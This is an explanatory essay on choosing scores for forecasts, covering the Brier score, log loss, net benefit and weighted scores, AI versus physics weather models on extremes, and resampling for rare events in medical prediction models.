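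Recommending a forecast of 54 feet for the levee town is consistent with objecting to exaggeration, because the 49-to-1 loss still penalizes false alarms. A forecast of 54 feet has a loss of 14 in every dry spring. If the snowpack is thin and the chance of a flood is only 1 percent, a forecast of 40 feet has an expected loss of 6.9 and a forecast of 54 feet has one of 13.9, so the forecaster should say 40. If only the flood years are graded, false alarms carry no penalty, and the forecaster might as well predict a flood every spring.

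One way to avoid this problem is to sort the cases by forecast instead of by outcome, for example by checking what happened whenever the forecaster predicted a record. Zhang and colleagues did this with cases in which HRES and a version of GraphCast both predicted a record, and HRES still did better, though there were far fewer cases. They also raised and lowered each model's forecasts by a multiple of their usual spread at that place and time of year, which should offset some of the muting that comes from predicting an average. HRES was again better at telling records from other weather. These checks make it harder to attribute the whole result to selecting the records. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two 2026 studies which found that, after statistical correction, AI models trained on squared difference contain more information about extremes than physics-based models.

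### Scores that give more weight to extremes

Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt the usual scores for single-number forecasts so that they emphasize extremes without causing the dilemma. For forecasts that give a probability for every possible value, statisticians have developed weighted scores, often starting from the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For each height z, the CRPS takes the difference between the forecast probability F(z) that the river stays at or below z and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it did and 0 if it went higher. The score adds up the squares of these differences over all heights.

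The weighted version multiplies each squared difference by a weight w(z) before adding them up:

weighted score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − outcome at z)² dz

The user chooses the weights in advance. The levee town might give a weight of 1 to heights above 50 feet and 0 to heights below, because it doesn't care whether the river crests at 35 or 40 feet. The next table shows scores for three forecasters over 100 springs, five of which have a flood. Lower scores are better.

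| Forecast every spring | Score from the 5 flood springs | Score from all 100 springs |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent for 40 feet, 5 percent for 54 feet | 18.05 | 19 |
| Certain to crest at 40 feet | 20 | 20 |
| Certain to crest at 54 feet | 0 | 380 |

The score emphasizes dangerous heights but also counts the dry springs, when the third forecaster wrongly predicted a crest above 50 feet. Because the weights are fixed beforehand, no forecaster can improve the expected score by stating anything other than the true probabilities.

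But the honest forecaster beats the second one by only 1 point in 20, although never buying sandbags costs the town two and a half times as much as buying them every spring. The weights emphasize certain heights but don't account for what a miss or a false alarm costs the town.

Weighting also has a statistical disadvantage, which is that a weighted score discards some of the evidence. Lerch and colleagues note that a classic result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, suggests the unweighted log score is better for testing whether two forecasters differ in skill. A council that wants to know who forecasts the river best may learn more from an unweighted score, and can then use the weighted one to see who is better near the top of the levee.

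### AI models that give probabilities

Newer AI weather models produce many possible futures instead of one average, which avoids the blur unless someone averages the forecasts. In the four-town example, each town would be hit by an 80-mile-an-hour storm in about a quarter of the forecasts. A town that should prepare when its risk reaches 10 percent could see that its risk was about 25 percent.

Wessel and colleagues tested two of these models on the heat of 2022. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, uses diffusion, a method that gradually turns random noise into a plausible weather map. WeatherNext 2 was trained to minimize the CRPS. The researchers compared both models with the European Centre's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. They also tested a version of that ensemble with a standard statistical correction for its past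 errors, since weather services rarely publish the raw output.

They used the Brier score to grade each forecast's probability of a heat record. The first two rows of the table cover forecasts three days ahead, and the third covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

| Measure | Physics ensemble | Corrected physics ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
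| Records that happened for each one expected | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | About 0.97 |
| Share of records hotter than every forecast in the set | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The physics ensemble predicted too few records, its corrected version predicted too many, and the two AI models predicted close to the right number. On the last measure alone, the corrected ensemble looks as good as the AI models, but that measure covers only occasions when a record happened. Predicting too many records improves its result on that measure but worsens its Brier score. Both AI models also did better than the physics ensemble on a weighted CRPS, which accounts for how hot it got as well as whether the temperature passed a threshold.

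On 19 July 2022, during a heat wave, the temperature in London was higher than in all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier. The AI models still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. They were not better everywhere. In Brussels, their early forecasts were too hot, and those made closer to the day were more accurate.

These results depend on the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues used two standard estimates of 2022 temperatures. One contained 622,799 records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models did clearly better than the physics ensemble on the estimate they had been tuned to, but the physics ensemble sometimes did better on the other. They therefore checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier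 score for records by 10 percent at three days and 19 percent at three and a half, and WeatherGen improved it by 7 and 16 percent. Even so, 50 to 52 percent of the station records were hotter than every forecast from the AI models, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to avoid the smoothing but to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because they learn from the same historical data. Even so, the newer models have beaten the physics ensemble on heat. This supports the view that much of the earlier weakness came from training models to predict an average. How much is still uncertain, because the newer models differ from the older ones in more than their loss, and the two studies used different years and different physics-based models for comparison.

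The evidence for the newer models also comes from one year and one variable, temperature. Temperature changes smoothly from place to place, which makes it easier to predict and provides many cases to evaluate. The comparison does not yet cover record cold or wind, which Zhang and colleagues examined. They also report that earlier AI models often predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models did, but underestimated the intensity of the strongest storms. One of those AI models, FourCastNet, improved substantially when its training data included such storms, so improving cyclone forecasts may require better training examples as well as a better loss.

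## What the squared score for probabilities assumes about costs

The Brier score, which Wessel and colleagues used for heat records, measures the error in a stated probability. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is (y − q)², where q is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 30 percent chance scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry.

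Squared difference rewards forecasting the mean, and the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1 is its probability. The best forecast is therefore the true probability p:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the variance of the outcome, which the forecast doesn't affect. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability.

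Many natural formulas fail this test. If the chance of rain is 30 percent and the council grades by absolute difference, a forecaster who says 30 percent has an expected error of 0.42, while one who says zero has an expected error of 0.30, so the honest forecaster gets a worse score on average. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) show in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* that the square is the only power of the difference that is proper.

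Even perfect forecasts usually have a Brier score above zero. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that perfect forecasts of events with a 50 percent chance have an expected score of 0.25. Rarer events give lower scores, so the Brier score is useful for comparing forecasters of the same events, but not for comparing a flood forecaster with a rain forecaster.

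### The costs inside the formula

The Brier score implies a definite set of costs, even though nobody enters a cost when calculating it. They are the costs faced by many people who act on the same forecast, each with a different decision threshold c, when the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A false alarm costs each person c and a miss costs 1 − c, so acting is best for them when the probability is above c.

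Suppose the forecast is 30 percent and the event happens. Everyone with a threshold below 0.3 correctly took precautions and adds no loss. Everyone else has a miss. The loss is 0.7 for someone with a threshold of 0.3 and falls steadily to zero for someone with a threshold of 1. Plotted against the threshold, the losses form a triangle 0.7 wide and 0.7 high. Its area, 0.245, is the average loss, which is half the Brier score of 0.49.

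The same calculation works for any forecast q:

if the event happens: ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2

if it does not happen: ∫ from 0 to q of c dc = q²/2

Either way, the average loss is half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues leave out this factor of 2 when they state the result, although the proof in their appendix ends with it. The omission doesn't affect which forecaster gets the better score. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the factor by using costs of 2c and 2(1 − c), which always add up to 2. Each error then costs 1 at a threshold of one half, as in ordinary zero-one loss, and the Brier score equals the cost-weighted zero-one loss averaged evenly over all thresholds.

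Shuford, Albert and Massengill published an early version of this result in 1966, Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Mark Schervish gave the most general form in 1989. Schervish showed that essentially every proper scoring rule is an average of this kind, with its own weights on the thresholds. Conversely, any nonnegative weights produce a proper scoring rule, because someone who knows the true probability makes the best decision at every threshold, so no other forecast can score better on average. Zero-one loss puts all its weight on a threshold of one half.

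Equal weight on all thresholds sounds neutral, but it puts little weight on decisions where a miss is much worse than a false alarm:

| How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm | Decision threshold | Share of the Brier score's weight |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99 times as bad | Below 1% | 1% |
| 9 to 99 times as bad | 1% to 10% | 9% |
| 1 to 9 times as bad | 10% to 50% | 40% |
| Less bad | Above 50% | 50% |

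The squared score puts half of its weight on cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss. That could suit a court deciding whether to imprison someone, but it doesn't suit a town with a levee, where failing to predict a flood is worse than a false alarm.

### Log loss counts extreme costs more

Log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. Its weight on a threshold c is 1/(c(1 − c)). If the event happens, the factor (1 − c) cancels and the integral is:

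∫ from q to 1 of (1/c) dc = −log q

If the event does not happen, the result is −log(1 − q). These are the two formulas for log loss, with no extra factor of 2. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining forecasts, checked the relationship numerically. In one simulation, both calculations gave an average shortfall of 0.0891 bits per round compared with an ideal forecaster.

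The weight is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 51 at the levee town's threshold of 2 percent. In terms of cost ratios, log loss gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000. It therefore gives extreme cost ratios much more weight than the Brier score does. The disadvantage is that this weighting continues however extreme the ratio, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens has an infinite loss, even if nobody's decision depended on it.

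### A forecast that changes the town's decision

The true probability of a flood in the levee town is 5 percent, and sandbags are worth buying when the probability is above 2 percent. The next table compares four forecasters by their expected scores and by the town's expected cost if it follows their advice.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Town's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
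| 0% | 0.0500 | Infinite | $2.5 million |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 | $2.5 million |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 | $1 million |
| 10% | 0.0500 | 0.215 | $1 million |

A forecast of 1 percent leads the town to skip the sandbags, which raises the town's expected cost by 150 percent. But the forecast's expected Brier score is only about 3 percent worse than the true probability's, and its expected log loss is about 21 percent worse.

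The Brier score hardly changes because forecasts of 1 and 5 percent lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 1 and 5 percent, which have 4 percent of the weight. Log loss gives those low thresholds more weight, but it still includes many thresholds that are irrelevant to the decision about sandbags.

The Brier score also ranks the 1 percent flood forecast above the 10 percent one, although the 10 percent forecast leads to the right decision. The score treats errors of the same size equally, whether the forecast is too high or too low. Log loss puts the two forecasts in the opposite order, which is the one the town needs. Hoessly repeats a similar example in which the true risk is 10 percent. A forecast of zero has an expected Brier score of 0.1, better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25 percent, although many people would prefer the 25 percent forecast.

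The council sees actual scores, not expected ones. The chance of no flood in 20 springs is about 36 percent, and if that happens, the forecaster who said 1 percent scores better than the one who said 5 percent under both formulas. A proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best score on average, but when events are rare, this can take a long time to show.

### Assel's objection and net benefit

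Doctors face the levee town's problem when a disease is uncommon, dangerous and easy to treat. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that the Brier score can choose the wrong test in such cases. They recommend net benefit, the medical version of Peirce's profit formula. For a decision threshold t, it is:

net benefit = (hits / patients) − (t / (1 − t)) × (false alarms / patients)

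The fraction t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. At a threshold of t = 5 percent, it is 1/19, so the harm of 19 unnecessary treatments equals the benefit of one necessary treatment. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* reports that the use of net benefit in medical publications has grown since 2019.

Their main example is cancer surgery. The surgeon has to decide whether to remove nearby lymph nodes in case the cancer has spread to them. Removing them is relatively harmless, while leaving cancer behind leads to a recurrence. The cancer has spread in 20 percent of patients. One test detects half of these cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other patients. A more sensitive test detects 95 percent but wrongly flags half of the others. These are the results for 1,000 patients, with a positive test counted as a forecast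 of 1 and a negative test as a forecast of 0:

| Strategy | Missed cases | False alarms | Brier score | Net benefit at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive test | 100 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| More sensitive test | 10 | 400 | 0.41 | 0.169 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.158 |
| Treat no one | 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The Brier score favors the less sensitive test, which misses ten times as many cancers. It also ranks treating no one far above treating everyone. Net benefit reverses both rankings.

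Counting a positive test as complete certainty may seem unfair, because it makes the Brier score equal the error rate. Assel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the actual probability of cancer after each result. The gap shrank, but the less sensitive test still had the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139. After a negative result on that test, the chance that the cancer has spread is still about 12 percent, so the test is useless to a surgeon with a 5 percent threshold, who should operate anyway.

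Assel and colleagues also compared two miscalibrated models. The one that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than the one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at the 5 percent threshold (0.158 against 0.148). Assel and colleagues accept that the Brier score measures the overall quality of predictions, and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. But they object to using it to decide which test doctors should use.

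Calculating net benefit requires choosing a threshold, which is partly a matter of opinion. Assel and colleagues reply that doctors who prescribe antibiotics above a certain risk of infection have already made this judgment.

### Scores for a limited range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues accept that the full Brier score suits these decisions poorly. The problem, they say, is that it averages over every threshold, including many that no clinician would use. If reasonable surgeons have thresholds between 5 and 20 percent, 85 percent of the score's weight falls on thresholds none of them would use. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the plausible range.

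To calculate the average loss, we first replace any forecast outside the range with the nearest end of the range, which never changes a decision. We then calculate the Brier score of the adjusted forecasts and subtract the score that a forecaster with perfect foresight would get after the same adjustment. Finally, we divide the difference by twice the width of the range.

If sandbags for the levee town could cost between 0.5 and 2 million dollars, the town's threshold is between 1 and 4 percent. The limited score counts forecasts of 5 and 10 percent as 4 percent and leaves a forecast of 1 percent unchanged. The expected loss over this range is about 0.024 for the first two forecasters and 0.049 for the third. The third forecaster's loss is therefore about twice that of the others, whereas under the full Brier score it was only 3 percent higher than the best forecaster's.

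Flores and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer risk data, using the two competing thresholds for tamoxifen, 1.66 and 3 percent, as the limits. They compared four models. Two used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, one with information on breast density and one without. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and the researchers modified one of these to focus on a threshold of 2 percent during training.

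| Measure | Three ordinary models | Modified XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 0.574 to 0.606 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.155 to 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Brier score limited to 1.66–3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss limited to 1.66–3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model is 58 percent worse than the others on the full Brier score but about 18 percent better within the range that matters for tamoxifen. Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the limits of that range don't affect this ranking. The result comes from one dataset, and none of the models is good at ranking patients by risk, but it is a clear case where choosing by the full score gives the wrong model for a decision.

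The modified model would be a poor choice for other purposes. Its losses rise steeply at higher thresholds, so doctors shouldn't use it to tell a patient her risk or to decide on a treatment with worse side effects than tamoxifen. The limited score doesn't measure these losses. It is still proper, but a forecast of 10 percent gets the same score as one of 5 percent if both are above the range.

Hospitals may also be unsure how common a disease is, because developers often train medical models on data with an unusually high share of sick patients. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, therefore propose a version of log loss that averages over a plausible range of base rates. They note that a model can support good decisions if its probabilities are reliable near the relevant thresholds, even if they are wrong elsewhere.

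### How much of the dispute remains

Millard and colleagues show that, at any single threshold, the model with the highest net benefit always has the lowest cost-weighted loss, the loss behind the Brier score. If surgeons agree on a threshold of 5 percent, net benefit is the simpler measure, and there is no need to average over thresholds.

Flores and colleagues also repeated the comparison by Assel and colleagues with a million simulated patients. When they limited the Brier score to thresholds from 5 to 20 percent, it gave nearly the same ranking as net benefit at 5 percent. The main exception was treating everyone, which ranked below the less sensitive test because it does badly at thresholds near 20 percent.

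In this simulation, a model that underestimates risk gets a better full Brier score (0.15) than the model labeled "well calibrated" (0.17), although both rank patients equally well. With a million patients, chance can't explain the difference, so the label is probably wrong. The result for the two lymph-node tests doesn't depend on that label and is easy to check by hand. Averaged over thresholds from 5 to 20 percent, the loss is 0.059 for the more sensitive test and about 0.093 for the less sensitive one.

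The remaining disagreement is about averaging over several thresholds. Net benefit gives each hit a value of 1 at every threshold and changes only the penalty for a false alarm. Flores and colleagues object that this makes little sense when patients disagree about how bad the side effects are. A man with prostate cancer who minds the side effects more gains less from a correct diagnosis, because he also suffers them when treated. The costs behind the Brier score allow for this by holding the harm of an untreated disease fixed and varying the burden of treatment, which applies whether or not the patient is ill.

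The objection is sound, but it makes little difference at low thresholds. Averaging net benefit in effect gives each threshold an extra weight of 1/(1 − c), which rises only from 1.05 to 1.25 as the threshold c goes from 5 to 20 percent. Choosing the range of thresholds matters much more than choosing between the two averages. The limited Brier score also assumes that a miss does the same harm to everyone, which may not be true.

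### Levinstein's case for choosing a score by its decisions

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and they can rank the same forecasters differently. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), there is no obvious reason to prefer any one of the rules under which the true probability is the only best forecast. The philosopher Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the right rule for a person depends on the decisions that person expects to face.

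He starts with Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She loses 2 units of well-being if she carries it on a dry day and 3 if she is without it in the rain, so she should take it if she thinks the chance of rain is above 2/5. If this were her only decision, it would matter only whether her probability was above 2/5. But she may also have to decide whether to drive, cancel a picnic or accept a bet, and she doesn't yet know which. The value of her probability is then an average over these possible decisions. The average weights each threshold by the probability that she will face a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the amount at stake. By Schervish's theorem, this average is a proper scoring rule.

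For example, suppose someone offers Alice a ticket that pays $2 if it rains, at a price drawn at random between zero and $2. She buys it if the price is below $2 times her probability of rain. On average, she does worse than someone who knows whether it will rain, by an amount in dollars equal to her Brier score. The score therefore suits a person who is equally likely to face any probability threshold for acting, with the same amount at stake each time.

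Few people are in that position. Levinstein considers the chance that his house will burn down in the next year. Probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 would justify very different spending on insurance, so log loss is a better fit than the Brier score. But log loss also distinguishes sharply between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, which wouldn't change anything he did. For everyday rain, he prefers a score that puts most of its weight on thresholds near one half.

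The choice of score can also affect which information is worth looking for. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her baseball team won. She can either find out who pitched, which would move her probability to 75 or 25 percent, or try a source that has a 20 percent chance of revealing the result and otherwise reveals nothing. Finding out who pitched is better under the Brier score, where her expected loss is 0.1875 rather than 0.2, but the other source is better under log loss, where her expected loss is about 0.55 rather than 0.56. Some choices are the same under every proper scoring rule, though. For example, a poll of 5,000 voters is always better than an equally well-designed poll of 50.

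### Accuracy for its own sake

Levinstein's opponents, such as the philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, hold that accurate beliefs are valuable even if nobody acts on them. Joyce uses this idea to argue that our degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. The squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving each a probability of 0.5 would reduce the total to 0.50 in both cases. The first set of beliefs is therefore less accurate, regardless of the weather or any decisions based on those beliefs.

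Levinstein replies that the argument works only with proper scoring rules, and that this restriction is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy alone. Absolute difference also measures distance from the truth. But if someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball, giving all three colors a probability of zero produces a total absolute error of 1, while giving each a probability of one third produces 4/3. Beliefs like the first set would lead to bad bets, so a person who cares about decisions has a reason to reject absolute difference. Levinstein grants that there may also be a reason for someone who cares only about accuracy, but it would have to be a different one.

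Levinstein accepts that a belief about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand should count for very little, because we are unlikely to bet on it. That seems right for sand, but his view would also give little weight to beliefs about how distant galaxies formed. Few practical decisions depend on those beliefs, yet astronomers still want to get them right. He could reply that scientists make decisions about which experiments to run, but these decisions seem to matter because the answers to their questions are worth knowing.

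People who value accuracy for its own sake still have to choose a formula for measuring it, and most of those who think only one formula is correct choose the Brier score. By that measure, the forecaster who gives the levee town a 1 percent chance of a flood is more accurate than the one who says 10 percent, because the first forecast is 4 percentage points from the true chance and the second is 5. The council can accept this and still hire the second forecaster, because that forecaster's error costs the town nothing.

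## Where the costs should enter: in training, in the forecast or in the decision

Choosing a forecaster by what the errors cost is one way for the council to use its cost figures. It could instead give them to the people who build a forecasting program, so that training steers the program away from expensive errors. Or it could ask for an honest probability and use the costs only when it decides whether to buy sandbags. The case for waiting until the decision is the separation argument, which divides the work between forecaster and user:

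1. The forecaster can state calibrated probabilities without knowing what anyone's errors cost.
2. The user knows what each action costs under each outcome.
3. The probabilities and the costs together determine which action has the lowest expected cost.
4. So the forecaster's training doesn't need the costs.

The third step is the calculation that sets the decision threshold. Proper scoring rules support the first step, because they give the true probability the best expected score whatever the user's costs are.

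The main advantage of separating the forecast from the decision is that one forecast can serve many users. If the chance of a flood is 5 percent, the levee town should buy sandbags, because its threshold is 2 percent. A farmer downstream with a threshold of 10 percent can use the same forecast and leave the cattle in place. If the price of sandbags rises to 3 million dollars, the town's threshold rises to 6 percent and it should no longer buy them at a 5 percent chance of flooding, but nobody has to retrain the program.

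### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Philosophers of science have had the same dispute about scientists. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Accepting a hypothesis therefore requires a threshold, as issuing a label does.

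Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. Someone who wants to give it to children should demand a higher probability than someone who wants to give it to animals, and the scientist can't know every use in advance.

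Rudner had anticipated this reply. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 5 percent confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. But Rudner's objection still has some practical force, because someone has to decide when a forecast is good enough to publish, and it is reasonable to check a flood forecast more carefully than a forecast of a light shower.

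Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the consequences of error matter even earlier, when scientists turn observations into data. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumors on the same liver slides. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous makes needless regulation more likely, while calling it harmless makes it more likely that a poison stays in use. Any probability later calculated from the counts depends on these choices.

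People who train prediction models make similar choices. For example, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, 2022) trained models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, and counted borderline tumors as malignant. A surgeon who would treat borderline tumors less aggressively than malignant ones needs a different probability. A model could instead give separate probabilities for benign, borderline and malignant tumors, and the surgeon could assign a cost to each kind of error. Someone would still have to decide which tumors are borderline, so Jeffrey's division of labor works only once people have agreed on the labels.

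### Elkan's rule for putting costs into training

Costs are commonly put into training in two ways. The first is to weight each example, so that an error on a flood spring adds, say, 49 times as much to the training loss as an error on a dry one. The second is resampling, which changes how many examples of each kind the program sees. Undersampling deletes common cases, and oversampling copies rare ones. SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates new rare cases. It picks a rare case and one of its five nearest rare neighbors, then places a new case at a random point between them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 34,000 works that cite the original SMOTE paper.

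Elkan worked out how much to resample or reweight. Suppose a training method produces programs that predict an event when its probability is above one half, and the user wants a threshold of p\* instead. The number of training examples without the event should then be multiplied by:

p\* / (1 − p\*)

For the levee town, this factor is 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. Suppose the snow pointed to a 2 percent chance of a flood in 1,000 past springs. About 20 had floods and 980 did not. Keeping one dry spring in 49 leaves 20 of each, so the program learns that such springs have a 50 percent chance of a flood. In springs with a higher true chance, it will predict a flood, as the town wants. If the method's own threshold is p₀ instead of one half, the factor is also multiplied by (1 − p₀)/p₀.

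Resampling until both labels are equally common, as in the sorting-office example, sets the threshold at the base rate, whatever the errors cost.

Resampling also changes the stated probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Removing 48 of every 49 dry springs multiplies the odds of a flood by 49, so when the true chance is 5 percent, the program will output 72 percent. The town makes the right decision if it uses a threshold of 50 percent, but the farmer with a threshold of 10 percent will move the cattle when the true chance is too low to justify it.

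Anyone who knows the factor can undo the change by dividing the odds by 49. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction and their consequences*, proposed a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and on data from a stroke trial, the correction generally improved calibration, and the models ranked patients by risk just as well.

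Although Elkan supplied the rule, he recommended training on the unaltered data and applying the costs afterwards. He argued that resampling has little effect on what common methods learn. Some programs, for example, learn separately what flood springs and dry springs look like, then combine the two descriptions with the base rate. Removing dry springs at random changes the base rate but does not improve either description.

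Decision trees sort cases using a series of questions, such as whether the snow is more than three feet deep. Elkan proved that changing the base rate doesn't affect which questions one standard method chooses, and he expected the effect on similar methods to be small. But the base rate does affect pruning, which removes branches that seem unnecessary. When an event is rare, a popular program called C4.5 often prunes the tree until it gives every case the common label. Elkan solved this by leaving the tree unpruned and adjusting the probabilities in branches with few cases.

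Applying costs afterwards also suits cases where costs vary from one decision to the next, as they do with the bank's credit card purchases. A program with one fixed set of label weights has the right threshold for only one size of purchase.

### When the model is too simple

The separation argument depends on training being able to produce good probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010) shows that if the model can represent the true probabilities, ordinary training finds them as the amount of data grows, and moving the threshold then gives the lowest expected cost at every cost ratio. The paper also shows that if the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, some of its probabilities must be wrong, and which errors are least harmful depends on the costs.

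For example, suppose a program for the levee town can divide springs into only two groups by snow depth, and must give every spring in a group the same probability. The last two columns show the probabilities it learns with ordinary log loss and with Elkan's weights, with the weighted probabilities converted back to the true base rate.

| Snow | Springs out of 100 | True chance of a flood | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
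|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 60 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Medium | 30 | 4% | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| Deep | 10 | 30% | 30% | 10.5% |

Ordinary training separates the springs with deep snow from the rest, because that split lowers the average log loss most. With a threshold of 2 percent, the town buys sandbags only in the 10 springs with deep snow, and its expected cost over 100 springs is 73 million dollars. Weighted training separates the springs with thin snow from the rest, so the town buys sandbags in 40 springs and its expected cost is 43 million dollars, the same as with perfect probabilities.

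Changing the threshold can't fix the first program, because the program gives thin and medium snow the same probability. With a threshold of 1 percent, the town would buy sandbags every spring, which would cost 100 million. But the weights that help the town would hurt a user with a threshold of 20 percent. That user should act when the snow is deep, but with those weights would see a probability of only 10.5 percent.

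Dmochowski and colleagues give a similar example in which a program has to separate two groups of points with a straight line. The best line turns as the cost ratio changes, and the best lines for two extreme ratios are at right angles. Moving the threshold shifts the line without turning it. With large amounts of data, however, the shifted line's total cost was only slightly higher than the best line's, because most of the extra errors were low-cost errors.

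They also tested the methods on 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank, using a simple model with five facts about each applicant. Moving the threshold earned the bank an average of 3.0 Deutsche marks per applicant, while weighting earned 19.8. The averages are very uncertain, with standard errors of 18.1 and 14.7 marks, but weighting had a statistically significant advantage in a test that compared the methods applicant by applicant.

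A more flexible model might make the weights unnecessary. In the snow example, a program that could form three groups would learn the true probabilities. Dmochowski and colleagues reply that flexible models need a lot of data, and that the effective amount of data is closer to the number of costly cases than to the total number of cases. One of their datasets had more than 41,000 recordings of brain activity, but only 830 contained the event.

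In the study by Flores and colleagues, a modified breast cancer model did better than ordinary models for decisions about tamoxifen, which also supports putting costs into training.

### Resampling in medical models

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared resampling with moving the threshold on records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumors, about 20 percent of which were malignant. They used logistic regression, with and without a penalty on large coefficients. With a threshold of 50 percent, models trained on the original data found only about 30 percent of the cancers and cleared 96 percent of the benign tumors. Resampling raised the share of cancers found to about 70 percent and lowered the share of benign tumors cleared to about 76 percent. Lowering the threshold on the original models to the base rate, 19.2 percent, gave similar results.

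The resampled models were no better at ranking patients by risk, and the odds they gave for cancer were about four times too high. Elkan's arithmetic gives the same factor, since benign tumors were about four times as common as malignant ones before the resampling. A hospital that took these probabilities literally would refer too many women for specialized surgery. At thresholds of 30 percent and above, the models had a negative net benefit, so operating on nobody would have been better.

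In simulations with a base rate of 1 percent, resampling made the odds about 90 times too high, so a patient with a 1 percent risk would get an estimate of nearly 50 percent. Undersampling also kept only about 50 of 2,500 patients, half with the event and half without, which was sometimes too few to fit a model.

Logistic regression is a simple method, so Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six methods in 18 simulated situations in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. Models trained on the original data were always at least as well calibrated, on average, as models trained on resampled data. Resampling improved how random forests and support vector machines ranked patients, especially when only 2 percent had the event. But it usually harmed calibration, and shifting all the probabilities up or down didn't always repair the damage.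 In a few cases, a resampled model was slightly better at both ranking and calibration after this correction.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the test on ten real medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Resampling raised the typical Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method, and did not generally improve the area under the ROC curve. For undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left one model's area at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. The only clear gain in area was for low blood sugar in intensive care, from 0.88 to 0.91 with undersampling.

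The worse Brier scores are weaker evidence against resampling than they seem, because simple arithmetic can undo much of the distortion in the probabilities, and Andersen and colleagues did not test such corrections thoroughly. Resampling also rarely improved the ranking of patients, which is stronger evidence against it. If the ranking is no better, correcting the probabilities afterwards only gives the hospital what it would have had without resampling.

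### Trees, neural networks and tuned thresholds

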